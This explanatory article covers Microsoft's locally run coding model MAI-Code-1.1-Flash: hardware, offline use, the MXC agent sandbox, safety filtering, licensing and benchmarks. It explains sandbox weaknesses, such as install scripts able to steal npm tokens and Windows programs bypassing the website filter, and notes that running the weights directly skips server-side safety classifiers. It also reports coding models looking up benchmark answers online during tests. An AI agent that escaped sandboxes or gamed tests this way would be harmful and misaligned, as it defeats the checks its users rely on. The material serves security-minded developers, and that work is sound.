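MAI-Code-1.1-Flash is an optional download for one product and is far larger than the models Microsoft supplies with Windows, which include the small Aion models and Phi Silica. According to Microsoft's guide for Windows developers, Phi Silica runs on the NPU (neural processing unit) of a Copilot+ PC. An NPU is a chip that runs small AI models using little power, and "Copilot+" is Microsoft's label for PCs with a fast one.

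Most Copilot+ PCs can't run the coding model. It needs a large Nvidia graphics chip and doesn't use the NPU, and a Copilot+ PC can have as little as 16 GB of memory.

Windows also has two general tools for running models. Windows ML is built in, and Microsoft's *Advancing Windows for AI development* (2025) describes it as working across ordinary processors, graphics chips and NPUs. Foundry Local downloads ready-made models and runs them on the PC, and software companies can also use it in their own apps.

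The Copilot app lists the coding model under Windows ML, but the user still has to install llama.cpp, which runs the model. Visual Studio Code also uses llama.cpp, and downloads the model from a Microsoft cloud registry. The "Windows ML" label could mislead developers, because Windows doesn't currently include everything the model needs. Niehaus, for example, ran into problems because graphics files were missing.

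The hybrid features Microsoft has promised for Copilot+ PCs belong to the general Copilot assistant, not to GitHub Copilot. They would need models small enough for ordinary laptops, so they are unlikely to use MAI-Code-1.1-Flash.

### Does Copilot Code use it?

On December 4, Microsoft released a preview of Copilot Code, a coding assistant inside the general Copilot app for Windows. Despite the similar names, it is a different product from both GitHub Copilot and the GitHub Copilot app. Giret (2026), in *Copilot Code in Windows Copilot App is Now Available for Insiders*, reports that the preview is open to members of Microsoft's Insider testing program in the US and Canada who have a Microsoft 365 Premium or Pro subscription.

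Copilot Code most likely relies on the cloud, and there is no evidence that it runs MAI-Code-1.1-Flash on the PC. The preview has requirements for the user's country and subscription but none for the computer's memory. Hardly any of those subscribers could use Copilot Code if it depended on a model that needs 96 GB of graphics memory.

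## What stays on the computer and what the agent can reach

Running MAI-Code-1.1-Flash on a PC keeps the model's calculations there, but it doesn't take Copilot offline or limit what the agent's commands can do to the PC. GitHub (2026) called running the model and isolating its tools "separate concerns" when it released Copilot's local sandbox on October 7.

Suppose a developer uses a cloud model with the sandbox on. The harness sends the contents of report.py to a data center, but a mistaken command can't delete the family photos. If the developer instead uses the local model with the sandbox off, the contents of report.py can stay on the PC, but the same command could delete the photos.

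### What still leaves the PC

If a developer selects the local model by name, the harness doesn't need to send prompts, code or test reports to a cloud model. But Copilot still makes other connections, and 송 warned in October that choosing a local model doesn't mean working offline.

Signing in contacts GitHub's servers. Copilot's programs can also send *telemetry*, which is data about how people use them. Users of the command-line tool can turn telemetry off.

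The agent's tools can also send data off the PC, whichever model it uses. Fetching a web page sends the page's address to the site, and `git push` uploads the project's code. If the agent uses remote MCP servers, which are outside services that give a model extra tools, they receive whatever it passes to them.

Automatic model selection is riskier for confidential code, because when a session moves to the cloud, the files the local model has read go with it. Selecting the local model by name prevents this.

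It's also unclear whether the Copilot prompts Microsoft uses for training could include prompts to the local model. Users on individual plans who are concerned about this can opt out.

### Working offline

The Copilot command-line tool has had an offline mode since April. According to GitHub, this mode stops the tool from contacting GitHub's servers, turns off all telemetry and lets the tool communicate only with the model provider the user has set. To use it with MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, a developer could follow these steps:

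1. While online, install llama.cpp and download the weights.
2. Start the llama.cpp server with those weights.
3. Set the environment variable `COPILOT_PROVIDER_BASE_URL` to the server's address on the PC, and `COPILOT_MODEL` to the model's name.
4. Set `COPILOT_OFFLINE` to `true` and start the command-line tool.

GitHub's example uses Ollama instead of llama.cpp. Either way, the developer doesn't have to sign in. If the settings are wrong, the tool shows an error and doesn't switch to a cloud model.

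GitHub warns that if the address in step 3 belongs to a remote server, prompts and code still go there, even in offline mode.

Offline mode presumably covers only Copilot's own connections. If the agent runs `npm install` to add a JavaScript package, npm may still use the internet because it is a separate program. To prevent that, the developer can block internet access in the sandbox or disconnect the PC.

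Visual Studio Code is stricter, since it requires an account with Copilot access even for the local model. It is less clear whether the editor has to stay online after sign-in and download. Before the October release, *VS Code's Local AI Model Support Still Requires a GitHub Copilot Plan* reported that the editor's Agents window needed an active plan and an internet connection even for models on the user's own machine. Microsoft may have relaxed this since. Developers who plan to work offline can test the editor with the network off first, or use the command-line tool.

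### How the sandbox works

Without a sandbox, the agent's commands have the same access to files, networks and credentials as the developer's account. Copilot's local sandbox reduces that access with Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), an open-source program that turns a list of rules into operating-system controls.

The rules, called a *policy*, cover files, network connections and parts of the user interface such as the clipboard. For the sales-report program, a policy might let commands write to the project folder, read the Python installation and connect to the internet.

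MXC translates this policy for each operating system. *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*, a set of personal notes on the project, lists the defaults as ProcessContainer on Windows, Bubblewrap on Linux, and Seatbelt on macOS. ProcessContainer builds on AppContainer, an existing Windows feature for restricting apps.

Copilot then runs the agent's command inside the container as a *child process*, a program that another program launches. If the command tries to open a file that the policy doesn't allow, Windows blocks it. The model can't override the block by arguing for access, but Copilot can ask the user for an exception.

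In June, Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) recommended this kind of isolation for coding agents because it is light enough to keep editing and testing responsive. The Copilot command-line tool already used it.

On Windows, the sandbox needs version 25H2 or 26H1 of Windows 11 with specific updates. If the PC can't enforce a policy, the command fails instead of running without protection.

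### The default settings

The sandbox is off until the user or their company turns it on. In the command-line tool, `/sandbox enable` turns it on for the current and future sessions. In the Copilot app, the user turns it on for each project. The two programs keep separate settings, and GitHub's *Configuring local sandbox settings* shows that their defaults differ in one important way.

| Access for sandboxed commands | Command-line tool | Copilot app |
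|---|---|---|
| Project folder | Read and write | Read and write |
| Internet | Allowed | Allowed |
| Local network | Blocked | Allowed |
| Git and GitHub sign-in | Available | Available |

"Local network" includes servers on the developer's own PC and other devices at home or in the office, so the same test could fail in one program and pass in the other.

### Installing a package and running the tests

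Suppose the developer wants the sales report as a web page, and the agent decides to add a package for drawing charts. The developer is using the command-line tool on Windows, with the sandbox on and all other settings at their defaults.

1. **The command.** The model outputs `npm install` and the package's name. Copilot works out the policy and starts npm inside the container. To see what npm could access without running it, the developer can type `/sandbox policy npm install`.
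2. **The download.** The policy allows internet access, so npm can fetch the package.
3. **The files.** npm saves the package in the project folder. It may also use a shared package cache, since the policy makes some of these writable.
4. **The install script.** Some packages run a script during installation. It runs under the same policy, so it can't open a tax return in the Documents folder. It can change anything in the project, however, including the stored Git history.
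5. **The tests.** The agent runs `npm test`. Most tests pass, but one tries to connect to a database on the same PC and fails because the policy blocks the local network.
6. **The exception.** Copilot may offer to run the command again with more access. The developer can approve that one attempt, leave the command blocked or turn the sandbox off for the rest of the session.

On Windows, an approved retry can first loosen the limits on files and processes while keeping the network limits. If the command still fails, Copilot can run it fully outside the sandbox under the same approval. The database test would need that second attempt, since the network was the problem.

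Approving the command to run outside the sandbox gives it access to more than a database. GitHub's *Using local sandboxing* explains that a command outside the sandbox runs in its ordinary environment, which can include real passwords and access tokens. Changing the local network setting would be a narrower fix, although it would also let later commands reach the private network.

### Where the defaults are weak

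Step 4 exposes a gap because, by default, sandboxed commands can use the internet and read the configuration of developer tools, including access tokens that package managers store there. A malicious install script could read a developer's npm token and send it to an attacker. Turning off "Allow dev tool access" would close this gap, but some installations might then fail until the developer grants access to the folders they need.

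Git credentials have better protection. A sandboxed command gets a placeholder instead of the real credential, so a script that stole it would get nothing useful. When the command contacts an approved address, a *proxy* (a program on the PC that passes on network traffic) replaces the placeholder with the real credential.

On Windows, though, this proxy needs local network access, which the command-line tool blocks by default, so `git push` may fail until the developer changes that setting.

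Developers can also limit commands to certain websites, such as the npm registry. On macOS and Linux, the sandbox forces all traffic through a proxy that blocks all other sites. On Windows, the sandbox doesn't force programs to use the proxy, so a malicious one can connect directly to any site. This matters for MAI-Code-1.1-Flash because the PCs that Microsoft tuned it for run Windows. Blocking internet access entirely is safer on those PCs once the agent has installed the packages it needs.

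The sandbox doesn't check the code the agent writes. If the developer later runs the sales-report program from an ordinary terminal, the program has the developer's full access, even if a sandboxed agent wrote every line.

### Is it a security boundary?

A *security boundary* is a barrier meant to stop code that is actively trying to get through it. During the preview that began in June, according to the personal notes on the project, Microsoft's instructions for MXC warned that "no MXC profiles should be treated as security boundaries currently". The instructions also described the default policies as "overly permissive". Cloud Native Now's *Microsoft Introduces Execution Containers to Keep AI Agents in Check* quotes an analyst who made the same point about the preview.

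The warning was justified because, according to Microsoft's feature list at the time, the preview on Windows could not yet enforce a list of forbidden folders, block internet access or filter websites.

Microsoft removed the warning on October 6, the day before it released the first stable version. GitHub now describes the sandbox as "a secure execution boundary", a much stronger claim than the one in June. Some of the change reflects real progress, because Windows can now block access to forbidden folders and the internet.

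According to the personal notes, however, the isolation methods did not change when the warning was removed, and their author still recommends treating MXC as a guardrail against accidents. That seems right for Copilot on Windows, because programs can bypass the website list. Stopping an agent from deleting the wrong folder by mistake is much easier than containing a package that someone designed to escape.

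Millward reports that Jensen Huang, whose company supplies the RTX Spark chip, said at the October event that MXC would "revolutionize how agents are built and deployed". Several programmers on the forum Hacker News, however, doubted the quality of MXC's code, and one claimed to have escaped the sandbox but gave no evidence when asked.

Developers who need stronger isolation between the agent's commands and their PC can run the commands in a cloud sandbox, a temporary Linux machine that GitHub hosts. In the preview, GitHub charged for this by the second, at about 17 cents an hour for a session with 8 GB of memory. The local sandbox is free. A cloud sandbox also requires the project's files to be on GitHub's machines, and keeping them on the PC is one of the main reasons to use a local model.

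### Safety filters and the downloaded model

MXC limits the damage a command can do, whichever model issued it. It doesn't affect whether the model will help write malware or produce code with security holes. To prevent both, Microsoft relies on the model's training and, in the cloud, on additional filters.

Microsoft filtered harmful material out of the pre-training data or reduced its share, and later trained the model to avoid unsafe responses. It then tested the model on three sets of security tasks (CyberBench, CyberSecEval and SecRepo), but the model card doesn't include the scores.

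Microsoft ran further safety tests through its production service "with safety classifiers and filters applied". A *safety classifier* is a separate program that checks a prompt or an answer and can have it blocked. These tests therefore measured the model and its filters together.

Suppose the model alone would answer 10 out of 100 harmful requests, and the filters would catch nine of those answers. The test would record one failure, but someone running the same model without filters would get all 10 answers. Microsoft has not published separate results, so it is unknown how large this difference is for MAI-Code-1.1-Flash.

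The download includes the effects of training because they are in the weights, although rounding the weights to about 3 bits could change those effects somewhat. Classifiers and filters on Microsoft's servers are not included. Copilot could run similar filters on the PC, but Microsoft AI's announcement of the download mentions none, and there is no other sign of them. Even if Copilot has them, a person could avoid them by running the weights directly in llama.cpp.

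The August card also predates the PC version, and Microsoft does not appear to have published safety results for the compressed weights. For most developers, the practical risk is insecure code. Microsoft already recommends reviewing and testing the cloud model's output before relying on it, and the same remedy applies here.

### The license

Microsoft does not appear to have stated a license for the downloaded model. Its announcement gives none, and the August card refers only to the terms under which customers buy GitHub Copilot. The card describes the model as intended for use in Copilot and its supported programs, and adds that later integrations may have different terms.

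The MIT License, which allows almost any use, covers MXC's code. It does not cover the model.

A developer can technically load the weights into llama.cpp and connect the model to another company's coding agent. It is unclear whether Microsoft permits this, or whether a business could include the model in its own product or share a modified copy. Companies should ask Microsoft before doing any of these.

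This question will matter more after GitHub retires the model from Copilot on December 18. If the only license covers using the model within Copilot, it's unclear whether people will still have permission to run the file they downloaded.

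## How well it writes code

In Microsoft's own tests, the full-precision model fixed 72.6% of the bugs in SWE-Bench Verified and completed 62.9% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. It scored slightly higher than two small cloud models from other companies and used fewer tokens. No one outside Microsoft seems to have published scores for it.

### What SWE-Bench Verified asks

SWE-Bench Verified has 500 tasks, each based on a problem that developers fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the original description of the problem and the code from before the fix, and it has to change the code to solve the problem.

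The grading works as it did in MAI-Thinking-1's training. Hidden tests check both the fix and whether features that worked before still work, and the model gets no credit for a task if any test fails.

OpenAI put this set together in 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from a larger benchmark. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the set in February 2026, and its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons.

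The first is flawed tasks. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model often failed and found serious problems in 59.4% of them. In one, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the task description, so a model that fixes the bug but gives the function another name fails.

The second is that models may have seen the answers, because the projects and their fixes are public. GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact fix for one task when given a short piece of the task's description.

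Flawed tests lower every model's score, so they don't matter much when comparing models. Memorization is a bigger problem because some models may have memorized more answers than others. Microsoft says it removed held-out test material from its training data, but outsiders can't check this.

A model with internet access can also look up the fix. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) found that models from DeepSeek and Alibaba did so in 71% of early test runs. The researchers discarded those runs. Microsoft doesn't state in its model card whether it blocked internet access during its own tests.

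### What Terminal-Bench 2.1 asks

Terminal-Bench tests whether an agent can finish a whole job by typing commands. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) says the benchmark's 89 tasks cover software engineering, system administration, security, data science and other fields. Each task has a written instruction, an isolated environment, tests and a reference solution. The tests check the result, so the agent can choose its own method. Examples from Harbor, which hosts the benchmark, include fixing a security hole and debugging a program that does several things at once.

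Terminal-Bench 2.1 corrected 28 tasks from version 2.0. One task's instructions called for a PostgreSQL query but its tests required Spark SQL, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail. According to Terminal-Bench (2026), other tasks allowed too little time or memory, or relied on outside files that had since changed.

In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re compared 19 agents on the original and corrected versions. The corrections mostly raised scores, by up to 12 points, and left the ranking almost unchanged.

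### Microsoft's results

Microsoft ran four models with the same settings in the Copilot harness for Visual Studio Code. The pass rates cover the whole task, including finding the right files and using the tools. The token figures are averages per completed task.

| Model | SWE-Bench Verified | Tokens per task | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-Code-1.1-Flash | 72.6% | 8,600 | 62.9% | 17,000 |
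| MAI-Code-1-Flash | 71.6% | 10,800 | 51.7% | 14,200 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69.8% | 20,900 | 49.4% | 25,500 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 69.2% | 9,400 | 60.7% | 21,900 |

Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini are small models that are now outdated comparisons. Microsoft's *MAI Code 2 and Flash* compares the company's newer coding models with Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol.

### Which differences are large enough to trust?

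MAI-Code-1.1-Flash scores one point higher than the June model on SWE-Bench Verified, a difference of five tasks out of 500. That is too small to mean much, because the same model can score differently each time it runs the same tasks. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

The model's leads over Haiku 4.5 (2.8 points) and GPT-5.4 mini (3.4 points) are also uncertain. Liu and Han calculate that a test with 445 SWE-Bench tasks can reliably detect only differences of about five points or more, so all four models may be about equally accurate on this benchmark. The difference in token use is clearer, at least for Haiku 4.5, which used more than twice as many tokens.

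Microsoft's measurements of the same model can shift between reports. Haiku 4.5 scored 66.6% on SWE-Bench Verified with 27,300 tokens per task on Microsoft's June card, and 69.8% with 20,900 on the August card. The June coding model has the same score and token count on both cards, so Microsoft may have reused its old result instead of retesting it alongside the others.

MAI-Code-1.1-Flash scores 62.9 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, up from 51.7. Microsoft AI advertised this 11-point improvement as 22%, which is the relative increase. According to the announcement, the model was tested with Copilot's command-line tool, but the model card lists the Visual Studio Code harness.

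All four Terminal-Bench scores match whole numbers of tasks out of 89, which suggests that Microsoft ran each model only once. The new model completed 56 tasks and the June model 46. If their results differed on 24 tasks, the new model completed 17 of those and the June model seven. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 6% of the time. If their results differed on fewer tasks, the evidence for a real improvement would be stronger.

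The June model's earlier result is another reason for caution. It scored 54.8% on "Terminal Bench 2" in June, presumably version 2.0, but 51.7% on version 2.1 in August, even though the corrections in version 2.1 raised most agents' scores. Its token use also fell by a third, from 21,600 to 14,200 per task. Microsoft may have changed the harness or its settings. If the June model had kept its earlier score, the new model's improvement over it would be eight points.

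Version 1.1 is probably better at command-line work, which Microsoft AI said it had focused on, but how much better is uncertain. It beat GPT-5.4 mini by only two tasks on this benchmark, so the models could easily be equally good.

Microsoft's card for version 1.1 also gives no score on SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark OpenAI now recommends instead of SWE-Bench Verified, or on SWE-Bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages. Microsoft refers readers to the June card for more general benchmarks. The June model scored 51.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 35.2% for Haiku 4.5, and 65.5% on SWE-Bench Multilingual. Microsoft AI reports a 15% improvement on tasks in .NET, Microsoft's programming platform, but doesn't give the scores behind it.

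### Does it use fewer tokens?

Microsoft AI says version 1.1 uses 25% fewer tokens to complete a task in Copilot. Tokens per completed task fell by 20% on the SWE-Bench Verified benchmark but rose by 20% on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

The rise in tokens per completed task could come from solving harder tasks. If "completed" means solved, the June model used about 653,000 tokens to solve 46 tasks, and the new model used about 952,000 to solve 56. If the new model solved the same 46 tasks with the same number of tokens, the other ten would have taken about 30,000 each, roughly twice the June model's average. That is plausible for tasks the June model couldn't solve, so the new model may use no more tokens than the June model on the tasks both solved.

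Everyday Copilot requests are also likely to be simpler than Terminal-Bench tasks. Microsoft trained the model to adjust the length of its output to the difficulty of the task, so it could use fewer tokens overall and still use more on this benchmark.

If the averages cover only solved tasks, they also understate how many tokens a developer will use. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), which tested three other models, found that a typical failed attempt used 1.6 to 2 times as many output tokens as a typical successful one. On a PC, failed attempts may therefore take longer than successful ones.

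### Building web apps and reading images

Microsoft also tested version 1.1 on building web apps from text and pictures.

| Test | MAI-Code-1.1-Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web app from a text description | 74.1% | 11.5% | 58.3% |
| Web app from a screenshot | 42.1% | 10.0% | 39.3% |
| Vision2Web, Level 3 | 11.5% | 13.7% | 10.1% |

The first two tests are Microsoft's own, and the card doesn't explain how the company scored them. Haiku 4.5's result on the first looks odd, since Haiku used 60,000 tokens per task, more than three times as many as Microsoft's model, but passed only 11.5%. Haiku may have hit a limit or failed to start its apps in the required way, so the gap may be a poor measure of its programming ability.

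In the third level of *Vision2Web*, a public benchmark (He, Hong and colleagues, 2026), an agent has to build 27 complete websites, including the software behind the pages. For each site, it gets a requirements document and an average of 8.5 images showing how the pages should look. A second AI agent then uses the site as a visitor would and checks whether its functions work, and a separate model compares the pages with the images.

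The benchmark produces a functional score and a visual score, but Microsoft reports one number without saying which it is. None of the three results matches a whole number of websites out of 27, so the figure is probably a share of smaller checks. Haiku 4.5's 2.2-point lead on so few websites is weak evidence that it is better. All three models did badly, and developers cannot rely on any of them to build a complete website without help.

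### Evidence from developers' use

Besides running benchmarks, Microsoft measures what Copilot users do with the code. When it released version 1.1 in August, Microsoft AI reported that "code survival" had risen by 4% and return visits by 9% compared with the June model. It did not define either measure or give sample sizes or margins of error.

In July, Xu defined code survival as the share of AI-generated code that remains after 10 minutes of active editing. Microsoft AI may have used the same measure in August. The announcement doesn't make clear whether the 4% increase is relative or in percentage points. If survival started at 60%, a relative increase of 4% would bring it to 62.4%, while an increase of four percentage points would bring it to 64%.

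Xu's data on the June model are more detailed and cover developers who chose each model by name in Visual Studio Code between June 2 and July 24. The table compares other models with MAI-Code-1-Flash. A commit is a set of changes that a developer saves to the project's history, and a turn is one request and its response.

| Measure | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-5.6 Luna | Kimi K2.7 Code |
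|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code left after 10 minutes | −2% | −3% | +3% | +4% |
| Code left at commit | −8% | −8% | +3% | +6% |
| Suggestions accepted | −10% | −7% | +4% | −6% |
| Tokens per turn | −10% | +7% | +67% | +94% |
| Turns per commit | +28% | +17% | +17% | +11% |

Developers kept more of the June model's code than of its two smaller rivals' code, but less than of its two larger rivals' code. However, developers who choose different models may be doing different work. If they used Haiku 4.5 for harder problems, they would probably discard more of its code even if it were just as good.

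Microsoft reduced this problem with a second test, in which Copilot's automatic selection assigned the models, so the results are better evidence that the model itself made a difference. Users who got Haiku 4.5 were 11% less likely to return within two days than those who got the June model, and 37% less likely to return within four days. For GPT-5.4 mini, the figures were 6% and 13%.

Haiku 4.5 used 10% fewer tokens per turn than the June model when developers chose their model, but 11% more tokens in total when Copilot assigned the models. Although the measures differ, the reversal suggests that developers chose Haiku 4.5 for different work, which would skew the first comparison.

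Ten minutes is a reasonable period for measuring developers' first reactions to a suggestion. *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code* (2026) found that developers made most of their edits soon after accepting a suggestion, with a steep drop after 15 minutes. They usually kept the suggestion nearly whole or deleted it. Results over a longer period can still be quite different. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real sessions with coding agents, only 59.4% of the agents' code survived into commits.

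However, survival doesn't show that code is correct. Suppose the model deletes the json import from report.py and no test covers export.py. The developer sees nothing wrong, commits the change and discovers the broken export a week later. The ten-minute measure would still count any code the model added in that change as a success. It would also miss much of the value of a cleanup job, because good deletions leave no new code to count.

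Return visits are an even less direct measure of code quality, since a developer might come back because the model was helpful or because the first answer needed fixing. All these figures come from cloud models. A developer who waits two minutes for a laptop to read a long prompt may return less often, even if the code is just as good.

### Testing in the harness used for training

Microsoft trained and tested the model in Copilot's harness. This is the right test for Copilot users, who will run the model in that harness, but it may give Microsoft's model an advantage over Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, which other companies built. The test also doesn't show how well the downloaded model will work in another harness.

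Some models lose much of their ability when they move to a different harness. *DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) compared models on SWE-Bench Verified in four harnesses, before and after other developers trained them on coding sessions. Both trained models in the table learned from sessions in OpenHands, an open-source harness.

| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
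|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, before training | 25.2% | 26.8% | 27.6% | 14.0% |
| Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B, trained from it | 49.7% | 46.0% | 35.8% | 20.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, before training | 29.0% | 23.2% | 18.4% | 8.0% |
| SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B, trained from it | 52.6% | 44.2% | 8.4% | 37.6% |

The Nebius model scored 29 points lower in mini-SWE-agent, a very simple harness, than in OpenHands. Training raised its score by only 6 points in mini-SWE-agent, compared with 24 in OpenHands. The SWE-Lego model scored lower in OpenCode after training than before because OpenCode couldn't read most of its requests to use tools. The true losses may be somewhat smaller, since the trained models' OpenHands scores came from earlier reports and the other scores came from new tests.

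Liu and Han found that results depended much less on the harness. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent and repeated many of the tests. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the harness altered 13% of outcomes, the same share as rerunning the same harness. Even Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had no significant advantage in Anthropic's own Claude Code.

One exception was Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses on a larger set of tasks, apparently because OpenCode didn't ask it to continue when a long response was cut off. A problem like this can make a model look weak when the fault is in the connection between the model and the harness.

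MAI-Code-1.1-Flash probably falls somewhere between these two groups. Microsoft specialized it for one harness, like the models that lost the most, but trained it on far more varied tasks than those models, and MAI-Thinking-1 had learned to work with general tools. There is little evidence on how well gains from reinforcement learning carry over to a new harness. *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (Le, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found no significant gain in a new harness, but the small model it tested had barely improved in the familiar ones either.

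Anyone who connects the downloaded model to another tool should first check that it can open a file, edit it and run a command, because its benchmark scores are irrelevant if those steps fail.

Speed can affect scores too. Buchanan and colleagues found that moving an OpenAI model from one harness to another lowered its Terminal-Bench 2.1 score by up to 29.9 points, and that allowing more time closed the gap. A PC that generates code slowly could therefore run out of time and score lower than a data center running the same weights.

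### Independent tests

Until October, outside testers could use the model only through Copilot, which made it harder to include in standard comparisons. Now anyone with a large enough PC can test the compressed version in any harness.

New results may not be directly comparable with Microsoft's, because testers have moved to newer benchmarks. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* page lists that version as archived, with GPT-6 Astra in first place at 87.4%. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* now uses Terminal-Bench 4.1 and two other benchmarks. Testers also have less reason to evaluate the model because GitHub plans to retire it on December 18.

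Developers can run a small test with bugs they have already fixed. For each bug, they can restore the code from before the fix, give the model the original bug report and then run the tests that came with the fix. Repeating each task helps, because one attempt may succeed by luck. Such a test will reveal only large differences between models. Liu and Han calculate that with 45 tasks, even a gap of 13 points would show up clearly only about half the time.

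## Other coding models that run on a PC

Several other coding models run on a PC, and most need far less memory than MAI-Code-1.1-Flash. The strongest include Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen4-35B-A3B, and Poolside's Laguna S 2.1. Qwen3.8-27B and Laguna S 2.1 have higher published scores than Microsoft's model on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks. But the companies tested their models in different harnesses and with different limits, so the scores don't establish which model is best.

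### The main alternatives

Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B, a dense model with 27 billion weights, in August 2026. The Qwen team reports a Terminal-Bench 2.1 score of 73.0%, measured in Terminus, the benchmark's own harness. The 17 GB version that Migdał tested fits on a 24 GB graphics card with room for about 64K tokens of context.

Qwen4-35B-A3B followed on December 4. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) describes it as a model for local use, coding and long agent tasks. The model is a mixture of experts with 35 billion weights, about 3 billion of them active.

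The new model also has an unusual part, a lookup table called Engram, which adds about 20 billion weights, according to TrustList's *Qwen4-35B-A3B* (2026). The table stores information about short sequences of tokens. The computer reads only the rows that match the current text, so the table can stay on the PC's SSD, which is much slower than memory but usually has more space. Unsloth's guide to running the model, *Qwen4 35B-A3B*, lists the 8-bit download at 62.3 GB, of which only 40.5 GB has to be in memory. The 4-bit versions need 20.5 to 24.7 GB of memory, plus space for the KV cache.

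Laguna S 2.1 is the closest in design to Microsoft's model. Poolside's *Introducing Laguna S 2.1* (2026) reports that it has 118 billion weights, 8 billion of them active, and scores 70.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. According to The Next Web's *Poolside releases Laguna S 2.1*, it can run on a single DGX Spark, Nvidia's small computer with 128 GB of unified memory.

Google's Gemma 4 family includes a dense model with 31 billion weights and a mixture of experts with 26 billion, 4 billion of them active. Alibaba Cloud tested both on SWE-Bench Verified, the benchmark of real Python bugs, to compare them with its own models.

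The memory figures in the table are for the weights alone. Those for Laguna and Gemma assume 4.5 bits per weight, a typical size for a 4-bit format.

| Model | Total / active weights | Memory for weights | Context window | Coding score | Tester and harness | License |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-Code-1.1-Flash | 138B / 5B | 53 GB | 256K | Terminal-Bench 2.1: 62.9% | Microsoft, Copilot | None stated for the download |
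| Laguna S 2.1 | 118B / 8B | 66 GB | 1M | Terminal-Bench 2.1: 70.2% | Poolside | OpenMDW |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27B / 27B | 17 GB | 256K | Terminal-Bench 2.1: 73.0% | Alibaba, Terminus | Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B | 35B / 3B, plus lookup table | 20.5–24.7 GB | 1M | DeepSWE 1.1: 61.8% | Alibaba | Apache 2.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31B / 31B | 17 GB | 256K | SWE-Bench Verified: 52.0% | Alibaba | Apache 2.0 |
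| Gemma 4 26B | 26B / 4B | 15 GB | 256K | SWE-Bench Verified: 17.4% | Alibaba | Apache 2.0 |

Two other models are close in size to the smaller ones in the table. Meta's Muse Glimmer, from August, has 30 billion weights, and DataNorth's *Alibaba releases Qwen3.8-27B* calls it the most direct competitor to Qwen3.8-27B. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Mini is a mixture of experts with 26 billion weights, 5 billion of them active. 智东西's *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026) summarizes published results in which Qwen4-35B-A3B beat Inkling 2 Mini on 11 of 12 benchmarks and tied on the other.

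The Apache 2.0 license lets a company modify a model and use it commercially without subscribing to a product like Copilot. However, a company that starts with a small Qwen model may not get the same terms for a larger one. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* reports that Alibaba restricts commercial use of Qwen3.8-Max, which has 2.4 trillion weights.

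### Why some PCs suit a dense model

The two Gemma models show how the choice between a dense model and a mixture of experts depends on the PC. They use nearly the same amount of memory, but the dense one reads almost eight times as much data for each token it writes. The table gives the resulting speed limits on RTX Spark, which has a memory bandwidth of about 301 GB per second, and on an RTX 3090, a graphics card with 24 GB of memory and a bandwidth of about 936 GB per second. These limits assume a short text and no speculative decoding.

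| | Gemma 4 26B (mixture of experts) | Gemma 4 31B (dense) |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in memory | 14.6 GB | 17.4 GB |
| Weights read per token | 2.25 GB | 17.4 GB |
| Limit on RTX Spark | 134 tokens/s | 17 tokens/s |
| Limit on an RTX 3090 | 416 tokens/s | 54 tokens/s |

The graphics card's memory is small but fast. The dense model fits in it and can generate text at a comfortable speed even though it uses all its weights for every token. A model that uses only a small share of its weights for each token would waste some of that memory.

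A 128 GB RTX Spark PC, by contrast, has plenty of room for the dense model, but 17 tokens per second is slow for an agent, and a larger dense model would be slower still. The advantage of large mixture-of-experts models like MAI-Code-1.1-Flash and Laguna S 2.1 is that they can use the extra memory without reading all of it for every token. Laguna's 8 billion active weights would take up 4.5 GB at 4.5 bits each, which would limit it to about 67 tokens per second on RTX Spark.

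Tests on real hardware show a similar difference. Bartlett's RTX 3090 generated about 44 tokens per second with a 27-billion-weight model. In *Qwen's coding model came last. Then I read its answers*, Bartlett (2026) reports 190 tokens per second with a Qwen coding model on the same type of card. At that speed, the card can read at most 4.9 GB per token, so the coding model is probably a mixture of experts.

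Speculative decoding narrows the gap because it speeds up dense models more. With it, Qwen3.8-27B reached 44.7 tokens per second on an RTX Spark laptop. Qwen4-35B-A3B has its own drafting component, but llama.cpp uses it only when started with `--spec-type draft-mtp`.

Long contexts need memory as well. Only 16 of the 64 layers in Qwen3.8-27B store keys and values for the whole text. Each keeps four pairs of vectors per token, with 256 numbers in each vector. At 16 bits per number, the formula for the KV cache gives

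$$2 \times 4 \times 256 \times 2 \times 16 = 65{,}536 \text{ bytes per token}$$

The full context of 262,144 tokens would therefore need about 17 GB, as much as the 4-bit weights, so a 24 GB card can run the model but can't use its whole context window. An RTX Spark PC with 64 GB could hold both the weights and the full context.

### How much ability a mixture of experts gives up

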